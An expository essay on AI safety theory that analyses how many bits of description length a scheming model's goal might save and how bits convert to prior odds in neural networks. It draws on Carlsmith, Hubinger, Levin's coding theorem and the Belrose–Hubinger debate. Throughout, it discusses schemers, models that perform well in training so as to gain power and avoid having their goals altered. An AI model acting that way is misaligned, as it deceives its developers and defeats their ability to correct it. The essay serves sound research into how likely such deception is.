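# How strongly description length affects prior probability in neural networks, and how many bits would favour a schemer

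## Bits, odds and the question about schemers

In AI safety, a schemer is a model that performs well in training as a means of gaining power later. Developers train a neural network by adjusting its weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, in many small steps that raise a score called the reward. Some researchers argue that training could favour schemers because a schemer's goal can be simpler than the goal of a model that does not scheme. Computer scientists can measure simplicity by the number of bits needed to specify something. If a schemer's goal takes ten fewer bits to specify, how much more probable that makes the schemer depends on the conversion rate between bits and probability. Theorists can derive such a rate for idealised computers, but for neural networks researchers have to measure it, and it may be different.

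### Schemers and the other models training might produce

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) sorts the models that could earn high reward into four classes, illustrating them with a model whose developers reward it for collecting gold coins. He defines an episode as, roughly, the period whose consequences training pressures the model to take into account. Training does not penalise a model for ignoring later consequences.

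- A model that pursues the specified goal has getting gold coins on the episode as its goal. Carlsmith calls it a training saint.
- A reward-on-the-episode seeker has the reward itself as its goal. It resembles an engineer who cares about good performance reviews and not about good widgets.
- A model with a misgeneralised goal pursues something that merely coincided with the specified goal in training, such as gold things in general, because coins were the only gold things around. Among gold cupcakes it would go for the cupcakes and lose reward.
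- A schemer has a goal that reaches past the episode, such as having as many paperclips as possible over all time. It collects the coins because high reward helps it, or other AIs, to power later on, for instance by keeping training from altering its goal.

All four may behave alike on the training examples, so good behaviour there does not show which one the developers have. Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% if developers use baseline methods to train a goal-directed, somewhat better-than-human model that understands its own situation.

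The simplicity argument starts from how many goals each class allows. The three non-schemer classes need goals closely tied to coins or to reward. A schemer can have nearly any long-term goal, provided that doing well in training really is a good route to power, since power helps with nearly all such goals. The shortest goal in that large set is likely to be shorter than the shortest in the small ones, so if training favours models with short descriptions, it favours schemers. Carlsmith accepts that schemers can probably have simpler goals, but he suspects the difference is quite small, and he gives simplicity arguments little weight beyond his other reasons for concern.

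Carlsmith distinguishes two ways simplicity could affect training. A simpler goal might free some weights for other work and so raise the reward. Training might also favour simpler models even among those with equal reward, which machine learning researchers call an inductive bias. Odds computed from bits concern this second effect.

### Description length and Kolmogorov complexity

Description length is the number of bits it takes to specify something in a given language or code. Each bit settles one yes-or-no choice, so ten bits can pick out one item from a list of 1,024.

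The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is its description length when the descriptions are computer programs: the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the object and then halts. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the example of a string of 10,000 ones. A short loop prints it, and the only part of the loop that grows with the string is the number 10,000, which takes about 13 bits. Most strings can't be shortened this much, because there are too few short programs. Fewer than one string in 2^k has a program more than k bits shorter than the string itself, so fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

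K depends on the programming language, but for any two general-purpose languages the difference is at most a constant C, whatever the object. For example, one can write a translator for Java programs in LISP. The translator followed by the shortest Java program for an object is itself a LISP program for that object, so K in LISP exceeds K in Java by at most the translator's length. The same reasoning works in the other direction. C can be ignored for long strings but not for short ones, which is why Grünwald and Vitányi remark that a statement of the form "K(a) = b" is "not very meaningful".

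This is a difficulty for the argument about schemers, which depends on a difference between two particular goals that may be a few bits or a few dozen. A change of language can move each goal's K by up to C, and so the difference by up to 2C, and a translator between practical languages takes at least thousands of bits. The theorem does not rule out a ten-bit saving in one language becoming a ten-bit loss in another. Carlsmith shares this worry, noting that discussions often dismiss the constant and that it is not clear to him when this is justified.

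There is also no program that computes K for every object. If there were, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with K of at least a billion. That string would then have a short program, which contradicts its K. Researchers therefore measure a complexity proxy, a computable stand-in such as the length of a file after compression. The experiments on neural networks that Carlsmith cites use Lempel-Ziv complexity, which counts the distinct pieces that a compressor finds in a string. A conversion rate fitted to one proxy holds for bits of that proxy, and applying it to another kind of bit requires a further argument.

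Two extensions of K matter for goals. One is conditional complexity, K(x|y), the length of the shortest program that outputs x when it receives y as free input. A capable model of any of the four classes will have concepts of honesty, reward and much else in its world model, its internal picture of the world. The relevant complexity of a goal is therefore the number of bits needed to specify it given that world model. Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese aesthetic of imperfect and impermanent things. *Wabi-sabi* may well take more bits to represent, but once a model has both concepts, directing it at one may take hardly more bits than directing it at the other. How many bits this takes is disputed.

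K also applies to functions. K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f(x) given x, so the function a whole network computes has a complexity.

### A prior over functions

The weights of a network with a fixed layout determine which function it computes from inputs to outputs. Many settings of the weights give the same function. Developers draw the weights at random before training starts, and the function prior, P(f), is the probability that the resulting network computes the function f.

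We can calculate the prior for a very small network by hand. One example is a single unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1. It multiplies them by weights w1 and w2, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. If both weights are drawn independently from a bell curve centred on zero, then a quarter of the time both are negative, and the unit always outputs 0. Another quarter of the time both are positive, and the unit computes OR, outputting 1 if at least one input is 1. The remaining half of the probability is split equally among four functions, such as copying the first input, so each has probability 1/8. These six are the only functions the unit can compute, out of sixteen possible functions of two binary inputs.

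Under Bayes' rule, if two functions fit the training data equally well, the ratio of their probabilities is the same after training as before it, so the prior still determines which is more probable. A real training run may or may not follow Bayes' rule.

### Odds in bits

Prior odds are the ratio of two prior probabilities. In the example, the odds of "always 0" against "copy the first input" are 1/4 to 1/8, or 2:1. Odds in bits are the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, so odds of 2:1 are one bit, 8:1 are three bits, and 1,024:1 are ten.

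Suppose that each extra bit of complexity multiplies a function's prior probability by the same factor, 2^(-a). The exponent a counts how many halvings go with one bit. Write ΔK, the goal saving, for the number of bits by which the schemer's goal is shorter than the non-schemer's. Then, dividing one probability by the other,

prior odds = 2^(a × ΔK).

With a = 1, the rate theory gives for random programs, a saving of 1 bit yields odds of 2:1 in favour of the schemer, 3.3 bits about 10:1, and 10 bits about 1000:1. With a = 0.3, a saving of 10 bits doubles the odds only three times, to 8:1.

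| Goal saving ΔK | Odds at a = 1 | Odds at a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2:1 | 1.2:1 |
| 3.3 bits | 10:1 | 2:1 |
| 10 bits | 1000:1 | 8:1 |

Because *a* is in the exponent, a modest error in it changes the odds a lot when the saving is large. At *a* = 0.3, reaching odds of 1000:1 takes a saving of about 33 bits.

The rule assumes that any bits saved on the goal are saved on the whole model, which is true only if the two models are alike in everything else. Carlsmith doubts that they are, because a schemer also has to reason about when to cooperate and when to defect, and that reasoning may need weights of its own. The rule also compares only two individual models. Comparing all schemers with all non-schemers requires adding up the probabilities within each class, and a class with very many members can have the higher total even if the other class contains the simplest model.

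Training can also outweigh large prior odds. Carlsmith imagines 2^100 schemer-like goals for every non-schemer goal, which is a hundred bits in the schemers' favour. He then supposes that one step of training can cut the set of candidate goals at least in half. A hundred extra steps would then be enough to cancel the prior, and he informally estimates that a large training run may have a million or so. He made up the 2^100 for illustration, but the comparison is fair because evidence and selection can be measured in bits, just as the prior can. A simplicity advantage of a few bits decides between a schemer and a non-schemer only where reward does not already separate them.

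### Simple because probable, or probable because simple

The rule is informative only if one measures ΔK without first looking at the probabilities. Carlsmith illustrates this with a murder in a town of a thousand people, all equally likely to be guilty. One can call "the murderer is a man" simpler than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" because it starts with a probability of about 50% and so needs only one bit of evidence to establish. If four residents fit the longer description, it needs about eight bits. Carlsmith calls this trivial simplicity. "Simple" here means "probable", so simple hypotheses are more probable by definition.

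Occam's razor claims that simpler things are more probable, where simplicity is defined independently of probability, for example as program length. This claim can be false. It fails in the town, at least for individual suspects, because all thousand residents are equally likely even if some are much easier to describe than others. It also fails for the single unit above, where AND and OR take about equally long to describe, but OR has a prior probability of 1/4 and AND has a prior probability of zero.

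The two senses are easy to confuse because every probability distribution has a matching code. Grünwald and Vitányi give the standard result that for every distribution P there is a code that describes each x in about -log2 P(x) bits. If simplicity is measured with that code, the conversion rate is a = 1 for any distribution, including the town's, and converting the bits back into odds returns the probabilities one started with. *Quantum Kolmogorov Complexity Based on Classical Descriptions* states a rigorous version of the razor that works in the other direction, fixing K first and then assigning each object a probability of 2^(-K).

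In discussions of scheming, the mistake is usually to confuse the class of schemers with its individual members. Very many goals would lead to scheming, so the hypothesis "training produces a schemer" may have a high prior, and one might call it simple for that reason, even if no particular schemer runs a short algorithm. Carlsmith treats the large number of schemer-like goals as a separate argument, the counting argument, and prefers that it not rely on simplicity.

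The usual defence of Occam's razor does not apply to goals either. Grünwald and Vitányi defend it as a strategy for learning from data, useful even when the source of the data is complex and the sample is small. Their defence does not assume that the truth is likely to have a short description. Carlsmith observes that a model's goal is not a guess about some true goal, so a preference for short goals would not make the model more accurate. Whether networks have such a preference anyway is an empirical question.

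### The steps from bits to odds

Getting from a claim about goals to a number for the odds takes the following work.

1. State the saving ΔK, along with the code it refers to and what the world model supplies for free.
2. Take the rate that algorithmic information theory provides, one halving per bit, and establish what it covers.
3. Fit a rate to a real input-output map by feeding it random inputs and recording how fast an output's probability drops as its measured complexity rises.
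4. Do the same for neural networks with random weights, which gives an exponent for the function prior itself.
5. Convert parameters into bits of prior probability, because some estimates of a goal's size count weights.
6. Check whether gradient training, which does not draw weights at random, keeps the prior's odds.
7. Put ΔK and a into the rule, and see how far the odds move when either of them changes.

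## Stating how many bits a schemer's goal would save

The usual argument that the goal saving ΔK is positive comes from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, in the talk transcript *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). Hubinger divides a model into parts whose lengths one could in principle count, but he does not count them. Carlsmith makes two rough calculations that set upper limits on the saving.

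### A model in three parts

Hubinger pictures a model as a world model, an optimisation procedure that looks for ways to reach a goal in that world, and the goal itself. Then

K(model) ≈ K(world model) + K(optimisation procedure) + K(goal).

He also assumes that training has been so thorough that every model still in the running understands exactly what the developers want and behaves accordingly. These models need essentially the same world model, because they all have to understand the world. They need essentially the same optimisation procedure, because they all have to handle the same tasks. Those two terms cancel when we subtract one model's length from another's, which leaves

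ΔK = K(simplest non-schemer goal) − K(simplest schemer goal).

Hubinger thinks that using only the simplest goal in each class is a good approximation for priors that favour simplicity. Carlsmith does not assume that training picks models in proportion to their simplicity.

To compare the goals, Hubinger borrows an analogy from Buck Shlegeris about three people who follow the Bible. Jesus Christ already wants exactly what God wants. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible turns out to require. Blaise Pascal wants something else, perhaps to study mathematics, and obeys to stay out of hell. A model like Christ has the whole training objective written into its goal, so the goal's description length includes all of the objective's complexity. A model like Luther has a pointer to where the developers' wishes can be found in the world, so its description length includes the shortest pointer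 that always leads to the right thing. A model like Pascal is a schemer, and its description length includes only the simplest possible long-term goal, such as one about paperclips or stamps.

The description length of a Christ or a Luther grows with the complexity of the training objective, while that of a Pascal, the schemer, stays fixed. So if the objective is complex enough, the schemer has the shortest description.

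Someone in the audience objected that a schemer must also model the training process and work out why to play along. Hubinger replied that this takes more computation but adds nothing to the description, because the schemer works out what the developers want while it runs and holds the result in its activations (the temporary values a network computes for each input) rather than its weights. Carlsmith suspects that the extra reasoning does need some weights. If so, the optimisation terms do not cancel, and ΔK overstates the saving on the whole model.

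Hubinger doubts that real models divide up this neatly, and he leaves the size of the gap open, describing developers as some number of bits "underwater". Ten bits would be manageable, and he thinks ensembling, which combines several models, might supply enough pressure in the other direction. Ten thousand bits might mean reshaping how training works. In what is evidently his reply in the comments, he adds that a gap of only one or two bits would surprise him for almost any training setup. These bits measure how strongly training favours the schemer, so they are already odds. They equal ΔK only if each extra bit of description exactly halves the probability.

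### What the world model supplies for free

The decomposition doesn't specify whether a goal's description has to include the concepts the goal refers to. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) uses roughly the conditional measure introduced earlier, K(goal | world model), which counts only the bits needed to make a concept already in the world model the goal.

With this correction, the saving depends heavily on what the developers are training for. Language models are first pre-trained to predict the next piece of a text. Almost all the difficulty of that task lies in modelling the world, and Hubinger and colleagues think the remaining instruction, to predict accurately, is almost trivial to encode. It is about as short as the simplest long-term goals, so ΔK would be close to zero. Carlsmith agrees that accurate prediction is a simple goal, but he does not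 see why it should be much simpler than seeking reward on the episode.

The comparison is complicated even in pre-training, because a predictor needs a rule for what counts as its data in unfamiliar cases, such as when several data streams could be the source or when no humans are left to collect any. A schemer can leave this rule out and infer, as it runs, whichever answer brings it the most power. But it needs its own rule for measuring how well its goal is being met, such as a way to count paperclips in any possible situation. Hubinger and colleagues expect the result to depend on which of these two rules is shorter.

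A goal like "satisfy human preferences", by contrast, requires specifying how preferences follow from the facts, or at least where in the world model to find them. They think this may take many bits, even with a perfect world model. The case for schemers over models that merely point at the right goal requires the pointer to be many bits longer than a simple long-term goal. *Making inner alignment as easy as possible*, the post version of the same chapter, explains how later training could create such a gap. Reinforcement learning from human feedback adjusts a pre-trained model towards answers that people rate highly. The model then has to encode which sort of helpful agent to imitate, which a prompt would otherwise specify.

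A commenter on Hubinger's talk argued that, to do well in training, a schemer needs a full specification of the training objective in its world model and a way for its planning to refer to it. An aligned model with the same world model could use that same reference as its goal, which might then take no more bits to specify than the schemer's. However, Hubinger's remark about activations suggests that if a model works out the objective each time it runs, its weights may contain no stored representation for a goal to refer to. So the size of ΔK depends partly on whether a trained network stores concepts such as "what my developers want" or rebuilds them as needed.

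### At most a million parameters for a concept

Carlsmith first estimates how many parameters (weights) a concept could require if a goal did have to contain it.

1. He takes GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to have on the order of a trillion parameters.
2. He supposes that at most 1% of a model that size, or ten billion parameters, goes to representing concepts as complex as honesty.
3. He supposes that the model knows at least 10,000 such concepts. (Webster's unabridged dictionary has about 500,000 words.)
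4. Ten billion divided by 10,000 is a million, so honesty takes at most about a million parameters.

If the simplest schemer goal took a single parameter, leaving honesty out of the goal would save at most 999,999 parameters, about a millionth of the model. Carlsmith considers this estimate conservative.

The division assumes that each concept has separate parameters. If concepts share parameters, honesty could use far more than a million, and the number of parameters it adds would depend on which concepts the network already has. This weakness matters less because Carlsmith does not think a schemer would actually save a million parameters. The million is a limit on the parameters needed to build a concept, and the schemer and the honest model both need to build it.

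### Pointers and the 50-bit limit

The remaining bits are those needed to turn an existing concept into a goal. Carlsmith models this step with the pointer from Hubinger's account, though he doubts that anyone should rely on it. In this toy model, the goal is an instruction such as "go for that", where "that" refers to a concept in the world model. It isn't obvious why a more complex concept would need a longer instruction.

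One could estimate the saving by imagining that the model keeps its concepts in a numbered database, ordered from fewest parameters to most. Carlsmith puts pleasure, at 23 parameters, in location 15, and *wabi-sabi*, at 10,000 parameters, in location 125,355. Written in binary, 15 takes 4 bits and 125,355 takes 17, so a model that pursues pleasure instead of *wabi-sabi* saves 13 bits. This result assumes that concepts that take fewer parameters to store also take fewer bits to look up.

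Carlsmith prefers a version that drops this assumption. All that matters is that some concepts are easier to point at than others, for whatever reason. Schemers, with more goals open to them, are then likely to have the shortest pointer. In his illustration the goals sit at the following locations, shown here with the length of each number in binary:

| Goal | Location | Pointer length |
|---|---|---|
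| Some schemer-like goal | 1 to 100 | 1 to 7 bits |
| The specified goal | 12,634 | 14 bits |
| Reward on the episode | 35,364 | 16 bits |

The shortest non-schemer pointer here takes 14 bits, so the schemer saves between 7 and 13. Carlsmith made up the locations.

To limit the saving without making up locations, Carlsmith supposes that the model has 2^50 concepts that could serve as goals, about 10^15. Each can have a different 50-bit string, so an efficient code needs at most 50 bits on average. If the simplest non-schemer goal has a pointer of roughly average length, then even a schemer goal whose pointer took no bits would save only 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. Carlsmith expects the details to be tricky and does not work them out.

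### How far the 50 bits can move

The schemer's saving depends on the code used for pointers. If every concept has its own 50-bit string, all pointers are equally long and the schemer saves nothing. For the schemer to save bits, some pointers must be shorter than others, but short pointers leave fewer strings for the rest, because the model must be able to detect where a pointer ends. Suppose one schemer-like goal has the one-bit pointer 0. All other pointers must then start with 1, so the remaining concepts need 51 bits each. The schemer saves the full 50 bits, but only because we designed the code in its favour. A less efficient code can allow a larger saving. One standard code for whole numbers puts a run of zeros in front of each number to indicate its length. In that code, location 1 takes 1 bit and a location just below 2^50 takes 99, so the saving could reach 98 bits.

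Carlsmith's assumption of an average pointer is also open to question, since what counts is the shortest pointer to any acceptable non-schemer goal. Suppose that a concept's location has nothing to do with whether pursuing it would lead to scheming. Of N concepts, let m work as schemer goals and n as non-schemer goals. The first usable schemer goal will then tend to sit near location N/m and the first usable non-schemer goal near N/n. Pointer length grows with the base-2 logarithm of the location, so

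ΔK ≈ log2(N/n) − log2(N/m) = log2(m/n).

With 2^50 concepts, half of them usable as goals by schemers and only one by non-schemers, a schemer's goal saves about 49 bits, close to Carlsmith's limit. With 1,000 usable non-schemer goals, it saves about 39. Hubinger gives a reason to expect more than one such goal, since a Luther can point at any of several equivalent Bibles. On these assumptions the saving is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the two counts, so it restates the counting argument and should not be added to it as separate evidence.

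A concept's location may well depend on training, however. Carlsmith suggests that concepts prominent in training might be easier to turn into goals. This would help a schemer that wants gold things for all time, but it would also help the specified goal and reward, which are especially prominent. If reward were among the first 500,000 concepts, as many as there are words in the dictionary, its pointer would take at most 19 bits, and the schemer could save no more than that.

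The number of concepts affects the odds, because each doubling raises the limit by one bit. If each bit halves the probability, the 50-bit limit already corresponds to odds of about 10^15:1. Carlsmith remarks that the precise number of concepts doesn't matter much, which is true of the share of the model's capacity that the pointer uses, because 100 parameters out of a trillion are as negligible as 50.

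A goal may also need more than one pointer. Hubinger says a model can aim at what the developers want in several slightly wrong ways, such as whatever this computer encodes, whatever the person in that chair says, or whatever the head of the company says. He compares this to a duckling that takes the first thing it sees for its mother. Ruling out the wrong versions takes extra description, so the right goal might need several concepts and a way of combining them. With five average pointers, the limit would be 250 bits. The schemer's goal may also take more description than it seems to. The commenter who raised the point about the handle doubted that making a goal long-term is simple, since the model needs a concept of the long term and some goals make sense only near the end of a task.

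Finally, pointer length has to correlate with something that training selects on. Carlsmith guesses that when training makes a concept guide behaviour, it can largely reuse the parameters that already represent that concept. If so, the extra parameters needed are the ones that connect the concept to the rest of the network, and their number may not correlate with pointer length.

He also points out that if training selected strongly for short goals, and the path it took did not affect the result, a model trained on gold coins might end up wanting to maximise hydrogen. This supposes that hydrogen is the easiest goal to specify. He is sceptical of this outcome, and most stories about schemers give them goals related to their training. Strong selection for simplicity would also weaken a schemer's reason to scheme, because faking good behaviour would not protect a goal that training keeps simplifying.

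### Three rulers

The estimates above use different measures of simplicity. Carlsmith separates two of them, and the pointer adds another.

- *Program length after rewriting.* Someone works out what algorithm the network implements, writes it in a language such as Python and measures the program. This is closest to Kolmogorov complexity, and it depends on the language.
- *Parameters used.* One counts the weights that the network devotes to the algorithm. Carlsmith prefers this because it needs no outside language and because parameters are a resource that training really does have to allocate. How to count them is unclear, particularly when algorithms share weights.
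- *Pointer length.* One counts the bits needed to pick out a concept from those in the world model. This depends on a code that nobody has observed in a network.

Carlsmith notes that Hubinger does not always distinguish program length from parameters. In the talk, Hubinger describes simplicity first as how hard an algorithm is to specify in the weights, and then as the length of the code needed to write it down.

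A saving on one measure of description length does not determine the saving on another. In the database example, *wabi-sabi* takes 9,977 more parameters than pleasure to represent but only 13 more bits to point at. That ratio does not apply to other concepts, because every concept from location 65,536 to 131,071 has a 17-bit pointer, whether it takes 5,000 parameters to represent or 50,000. Program length can differ from both, because a short program may need many weights if the network's layout suits it badly. Converting a saving from one measure to another would require measuring both on the same networks and showing that they rise together at a steady rate. Carlsmith uses one parameter per bit for convenience in place of such a measurement, and a parameter may be worth more or less than one bit of prior probability.

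A conversion rate fitted to Lempel-Ziv complexity has the same problem, because that proxy is none of these three rulers.

### Other figures

A much larger number, 9,000 bits, comes from a related problem. In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly*, Paul Christiano considers a model that learns to predict how a human would answer a question instead of answering honestly, as its developers wanted. Amadori, a commenter, quotes an illustration in which the world model takes a trillion bits, answering as intended takes 10,000 more and imitating a human takes 1,000 more. These numbers are assumed for the illustration, and neither model is a schemer. Amadori suggests that a gap like this would reflect what the world model treats as common, so truthful answers would take more bits to pick out if they were rare in the training data.

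No estimate from 2024 to 2026 of how many bits or parameters a schemer's goal would save seems to have replaced Carlsmith's. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris instead compare motivations by how far the behaviour they cause leads training to keep them. In their simplified causal diagram, reward-seekers, schemers and some mixtures of narrower motives can all do as well as possible, so which one training produces depends on what it favours among equally rewarded models. They write that there are, in some sense, vastly more possible schemers than models that seek reward or something close to it. One commenter replied that such counts are not evidence until someone connects them to the prior of an actual neural network.

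## The theoretical rate of one halving per bit

The rate a = 1 comes from algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded in the 1960s. Solomonoff studied how probable each output is when a general-purpose computer runs a program chosen at random. An output's probability is at least 2^(-K), where K is the length of its shortest program, and Leonid Levin later proved that it can't be much higher. Both results involve constants of unknown size.

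### Probability from coin flips

Suppose a computer reads its program one bit at a time, with each bit set by a coin flip. Once it has a complete program, it stops reading, runs the program and prints the result. No complete program can be the beginning of a longer one, because the computer would stop before reading the rest. A set of programs with this property is a prefix code, and a computer whose programs form a prefix code is a prefix machine. A prefix machine is universal if it can imitate any other prefix machine after reading a suitable translator.

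If coin flips choose each bit of a program, a program of L bits has probability 2^(-L). The probability of an output x, written P(x), is the sum of the probabilities of all the programs that print it. When the machine running the programs is universal, P is Solomonoff's prior, also known as the universal prior.

A toy machine with six programs shows how the sum works. This machine is not universal, but the arithmetic is the same.

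| Program | Probability | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | X |
| 100 | 1/8 | Y |
| 101 | 1/8 | Y |
| 110 | 1/8 | Z |
| 1110 | 1/16 | X |
| 1111 | 1/16 | none, because it runs forever |

The shortest program that prints X is one bit long, so X has a probability of at least 1/2. A four-bit program also prints X, which raises its probability to 9/16. Y and Z both have K = 3, so each has a probability of at least 1/8. Z's probability is exactly 1/8, while Y's is 1/4 because two three-bit programs print it.

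The lower bound, P(x) ≥ 2^(-K(x)), holds because the shortest program contributes 2^(-K(x)) and any others can only add to it. But the example shows that K does not fix the odds exactly. X is two bits shorter than both Y and Z, so one halving per bit would favour it 4:1 over each, but it is actually favoured 2.25:1 over Y and 4.5:1 over Z.

### Levin's coding theorem

An output might have no short program and still be probable because a great many long programs print it. Levin proved that on a universal machine this can happen only to a limited extent. His coding theorem, as Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, give it, is

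2^(-K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(-K(x) + O(1)).

The O(1) term is a constant that depends on the machine but not on x. Dingle and colleagues remark that the upper bound is neither obvious nor straightforward. Its proof uses the probabilities to build a short program for every probable output.

1. Run all possible programs in parallel, a little at a time, and keep a running total of the probability found so far for each output. The total for x rises towards P(x) and never goes above it. (One cannot simply calculate P(x), because one can't tell which of the unfinished programs will eventually stop.)
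2. Each time the total for x first goes above 2^(-k), for a whole number k, reserve a new codeword of k + 1 bits for x.
3. Check that the codewords fit. A codeword of k + 1 bits takes up a share 2^(-(k+1)) of all possible bit strings. If k is the smallest number for which P(x) is above 2^(-k), the shares for x are 2^(-(k+1)), 2^(-(k+2)) and so on, which add up to 2^(-k), less than P(x). The probabilities of all outputs add up to at most 1, so there is room for every codeword without any being the beginning of another.
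4. Find the length of the shortest codeword for x. The smallest k is at most 1 − log2 P(x), so this codeword has at most 2 − log2 P(x) bits.
5. Turn the codeword into a program. Steps 1 to 3 are a fixed procedure, so one program of, say, d bits can carry them out and decode any codeword. This program followed by the codeword prints x. Hence K(x) ≤ d + 2 − log2 P(x), which rearranges to P(x) ≤ 2^(-K(x) + d + 2).

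Suppose exactly 1,024 programs print some output, and each is 20 bits long. Together they have a probability of 2^(-10), and the construction gives the output a codeword of 12 bits. If d were zero, the output would have a 12-bit program, contradicting the assumption that its shortest is 20 bits. But if the decoding program takes 500 bits, the theorem guarantees only a 512-bit program, which is consistent with that assumption, so the upper bound rules out nothing for outputs with programs this short.

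The theorem also applies only to individual outputs, not to classes of them. Dingle and colleagues point out that a simple output can be exponentially more probable than a complex one even when complex outputs are collectively more probable than simple ones. For example, a 50-bit program might print the next 1,000 bits it reads. All strings of 1,000 bits then have a combined probability of at least 2^(-50), although most of them individually have a probability of around 2^(-1050). Schemers could likewise be probable as a class even if each one is improbable.

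### How a change of machine can reverse the odds

The theorem holds for every universal machine, but K can differ between two machines by up to the length of a program that translates between them (the invariance theorem). An invented example shows how this affects the number of bits saved on a goal.

Suppose a schemer's goal takes 10 bits on a machine U and an honest model's goal takes 60. At one halving per bit, the 50-bit difference gives odds of about 10^15:1 in favour of the schemer. Now suppose a second machine, V, prints the honest goal and stops if the first bit it reads is 0, and passes everything that follows to U if the first bit is 1. V is universal, because after a 1 it can do everything U can. On V the honest goal takes 1 bit and the schemer's goal takes 11, so the odds are about 1,000:1 in favour of the honest model.

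This is consistent with the invariance theorem. To imitate V, U must read a translator that contains the honest goal. The translator is therefore about 60 bits long, and a shift of that size is enough to reverse the sign.

V is contrived, but it is hard to rule out without assuming an answer. Choosing the simplest universal machine requires a language for describing the machines, and U and V each come out simpler when we use that machine's own language. If we describe them on U, V needs a translator of about 60 bits and U needs none. If we describe them on V, U needs a translator of one bit and V needs none.

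A universal machine can have a whole distribution over goals built into it in the same way. Given any computable probability distribution over goals and its matching code, the machine can decode a codeword if the first input bit is 0 and behave like U if it is 1. Every goal then has at least a quarter of the probability that the chosen distribution gives it. So choosing a universal machine is in effect choosing a prior, and Solomonoff's prior doesn't remove the need for that choice.

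So a = 1 holds on every universal machine, but only when description length is measured in that machine's own bits. In the example, V's odds are 10 bits against the schemer, whereas if we had measured the goals on U, we would have expected 50 bits in its favour. For this pair of goals, the rate that converts U's bits into V's odds is therefore −10/50 = −0.2.

### When the constants cancel

The constants cancel in a comparison if they affect both goals equally. If a machine requires the same 100-bit header before every program but is otherwise identical to U, every K rises by 100 and every probability falls by a factor of 2^100, so the odds do not change.

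The invariance theorem allows unequal shifts, so the saving is certain to keep its sign only if it exceeds 2C, twice the translator's length. With a 1,000-bit translator, the saving must exceed 2,000 bits. Hubinger's worst case of ten thousand bits would be enough, but Carlsmith's 50 bits would be far too few. A saving below 2C might still keep its sign on most machines that anyone would want to use, but the theorem gives no reason to think so.

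Levin's constant does not cancel automatically either, even on a single machine. Write e(x) for the number of bits by which log2 P(x) exceeds −K(x). The theorem keeps e between zero and a fixed maximum. The log of the odds between the goals is then

ΔK + e(schemer's goal) − e(non-schemer's goal),

which equals ΔK only if the two values of e are the same. In the toy machine, e was 1 for Y and 0 for Z.

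The same caution applies to the decomposition in which the world model and the optimisation procedure cancel, because the rule that K of a pair equals K of one part plus the conditional K of the other also holds only up to a constant. A model's total length can therefore differ from the sum of its parts by a few bits or a few hundred, and the error may differ between a schemer and a non-schemer.

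The choice of machine usually matters less with a lot of data. It gives some hypotheses a head start of at most a fixed number of bits, and observations that fit one hypothesis better than another eventually overcome it. This is why Solomonoff's prior is attractive as a theory of prediction. But if a schemer and a non-schemer behave identically throughout training, no observation from training can offset a head start that the machine gives to either one.

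Dingle and colleagues list the unknown constants among the main obstacles to using the theory in practice, but they see some grounds for optimism. Other researchers have made decent predictions by applying the coding theorem to very short strings, which suggests that the constants may be modest for the machines people actually use. That evidence concerns strings of symbols, and nobody has a comparable test for the goals of an AI.

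### Whether a neural network resembles a universal machine

Many input-output maps in science are not universal machines. Dingle and colleagues explain that one can compute the output of these maps for every input, so one never has to ask whether a program will stop. A network of fixed size is such a map, with its weights as the input and the function it computes as the output. Levin's proof requires a machine that can run the decoding program, and such a network may not be able to. For these maps, only a weaker upper limit on probability holds, without the lower bound. A function with a short program can have a prior probability of zero, as AND did for the single unit with two weights.

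A network also does a fixed amount of computation on each input, limited by its size, whereas a short program can run for a very long time. A program that scrambles its input a trillion times may take only a few lines, but a network that computes the same function might have to be enormous.

The machine learning researcher Nora Belrose and Hubinger disagreed about what this means for scheming in autumn 2023, in the comments below Belrose's essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023). Belrose wrote that networks favour simple functions, roughly meaning low-frequency ones, and that this "seems like good news for alignment". Hubinger replied that "essentially all" of his hope for the biases of neural networks came from their not being like an actual simplicity prior. For the theoretical case he cited *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, which argues that some short programs simulate worlds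 whose inhabitants deliberately make accurate predictions to influence whoever relies on them, much as a schemer does well in training to gain power.

Belrose, who would be "shocked" if the bias of networks had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity, replied that the comment was not about the Solomonoff prior. The two therefore agree that networks do not follow the universal prior, but disagree about whether the prior that networks do follow is safe.

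Hubinger's comment implies that a rate of a = 1 in bits of program length is the bad case. If the true rate is lower, the schemer's advantage shrinks, and it disappears at a = 0. But if the honest model's goal is longer, a lower rate cannot make that model more likely than the schemer. That would require a different measure of simplicity, on which the honest model is shorter, or some other bias.

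### Searching over programs and searching over weights

Belrose and Pope (2024) take the objection further in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They trace the current literature on scheming to Paul Christiano's speculations about malign intelligences in Solomonoff induction, the method of prediction that starts from Solomonoff's prior. They point out that nobody can carry out Solomonoff induction in the real world and that neural networks look nothing like it. In a later exchange, Belrose complained that Hubinger was applying conclusions about one learning procedure to gradient descent, a very different one. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of an arithmetic circuit whose structure, size and running time developers fix in advance, so training never compares a short program with a long one.

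If this is right, the coding theorem gives no value for a. The rate could be 1 or 0.1, or it might not be constant, and one would have to measure it.

One halving per bit can still hold when the size is fixed. Suppose that every string has exactly 1,000 bits, and that the machine ignores any bits after the program ends. A function with a 20-bit program then has 2^980 versions among the 2^1000 possible strings, so a random string computes it with probability 2^(-20). The rate holds because a simple function leaves most of the bits free to take any value.

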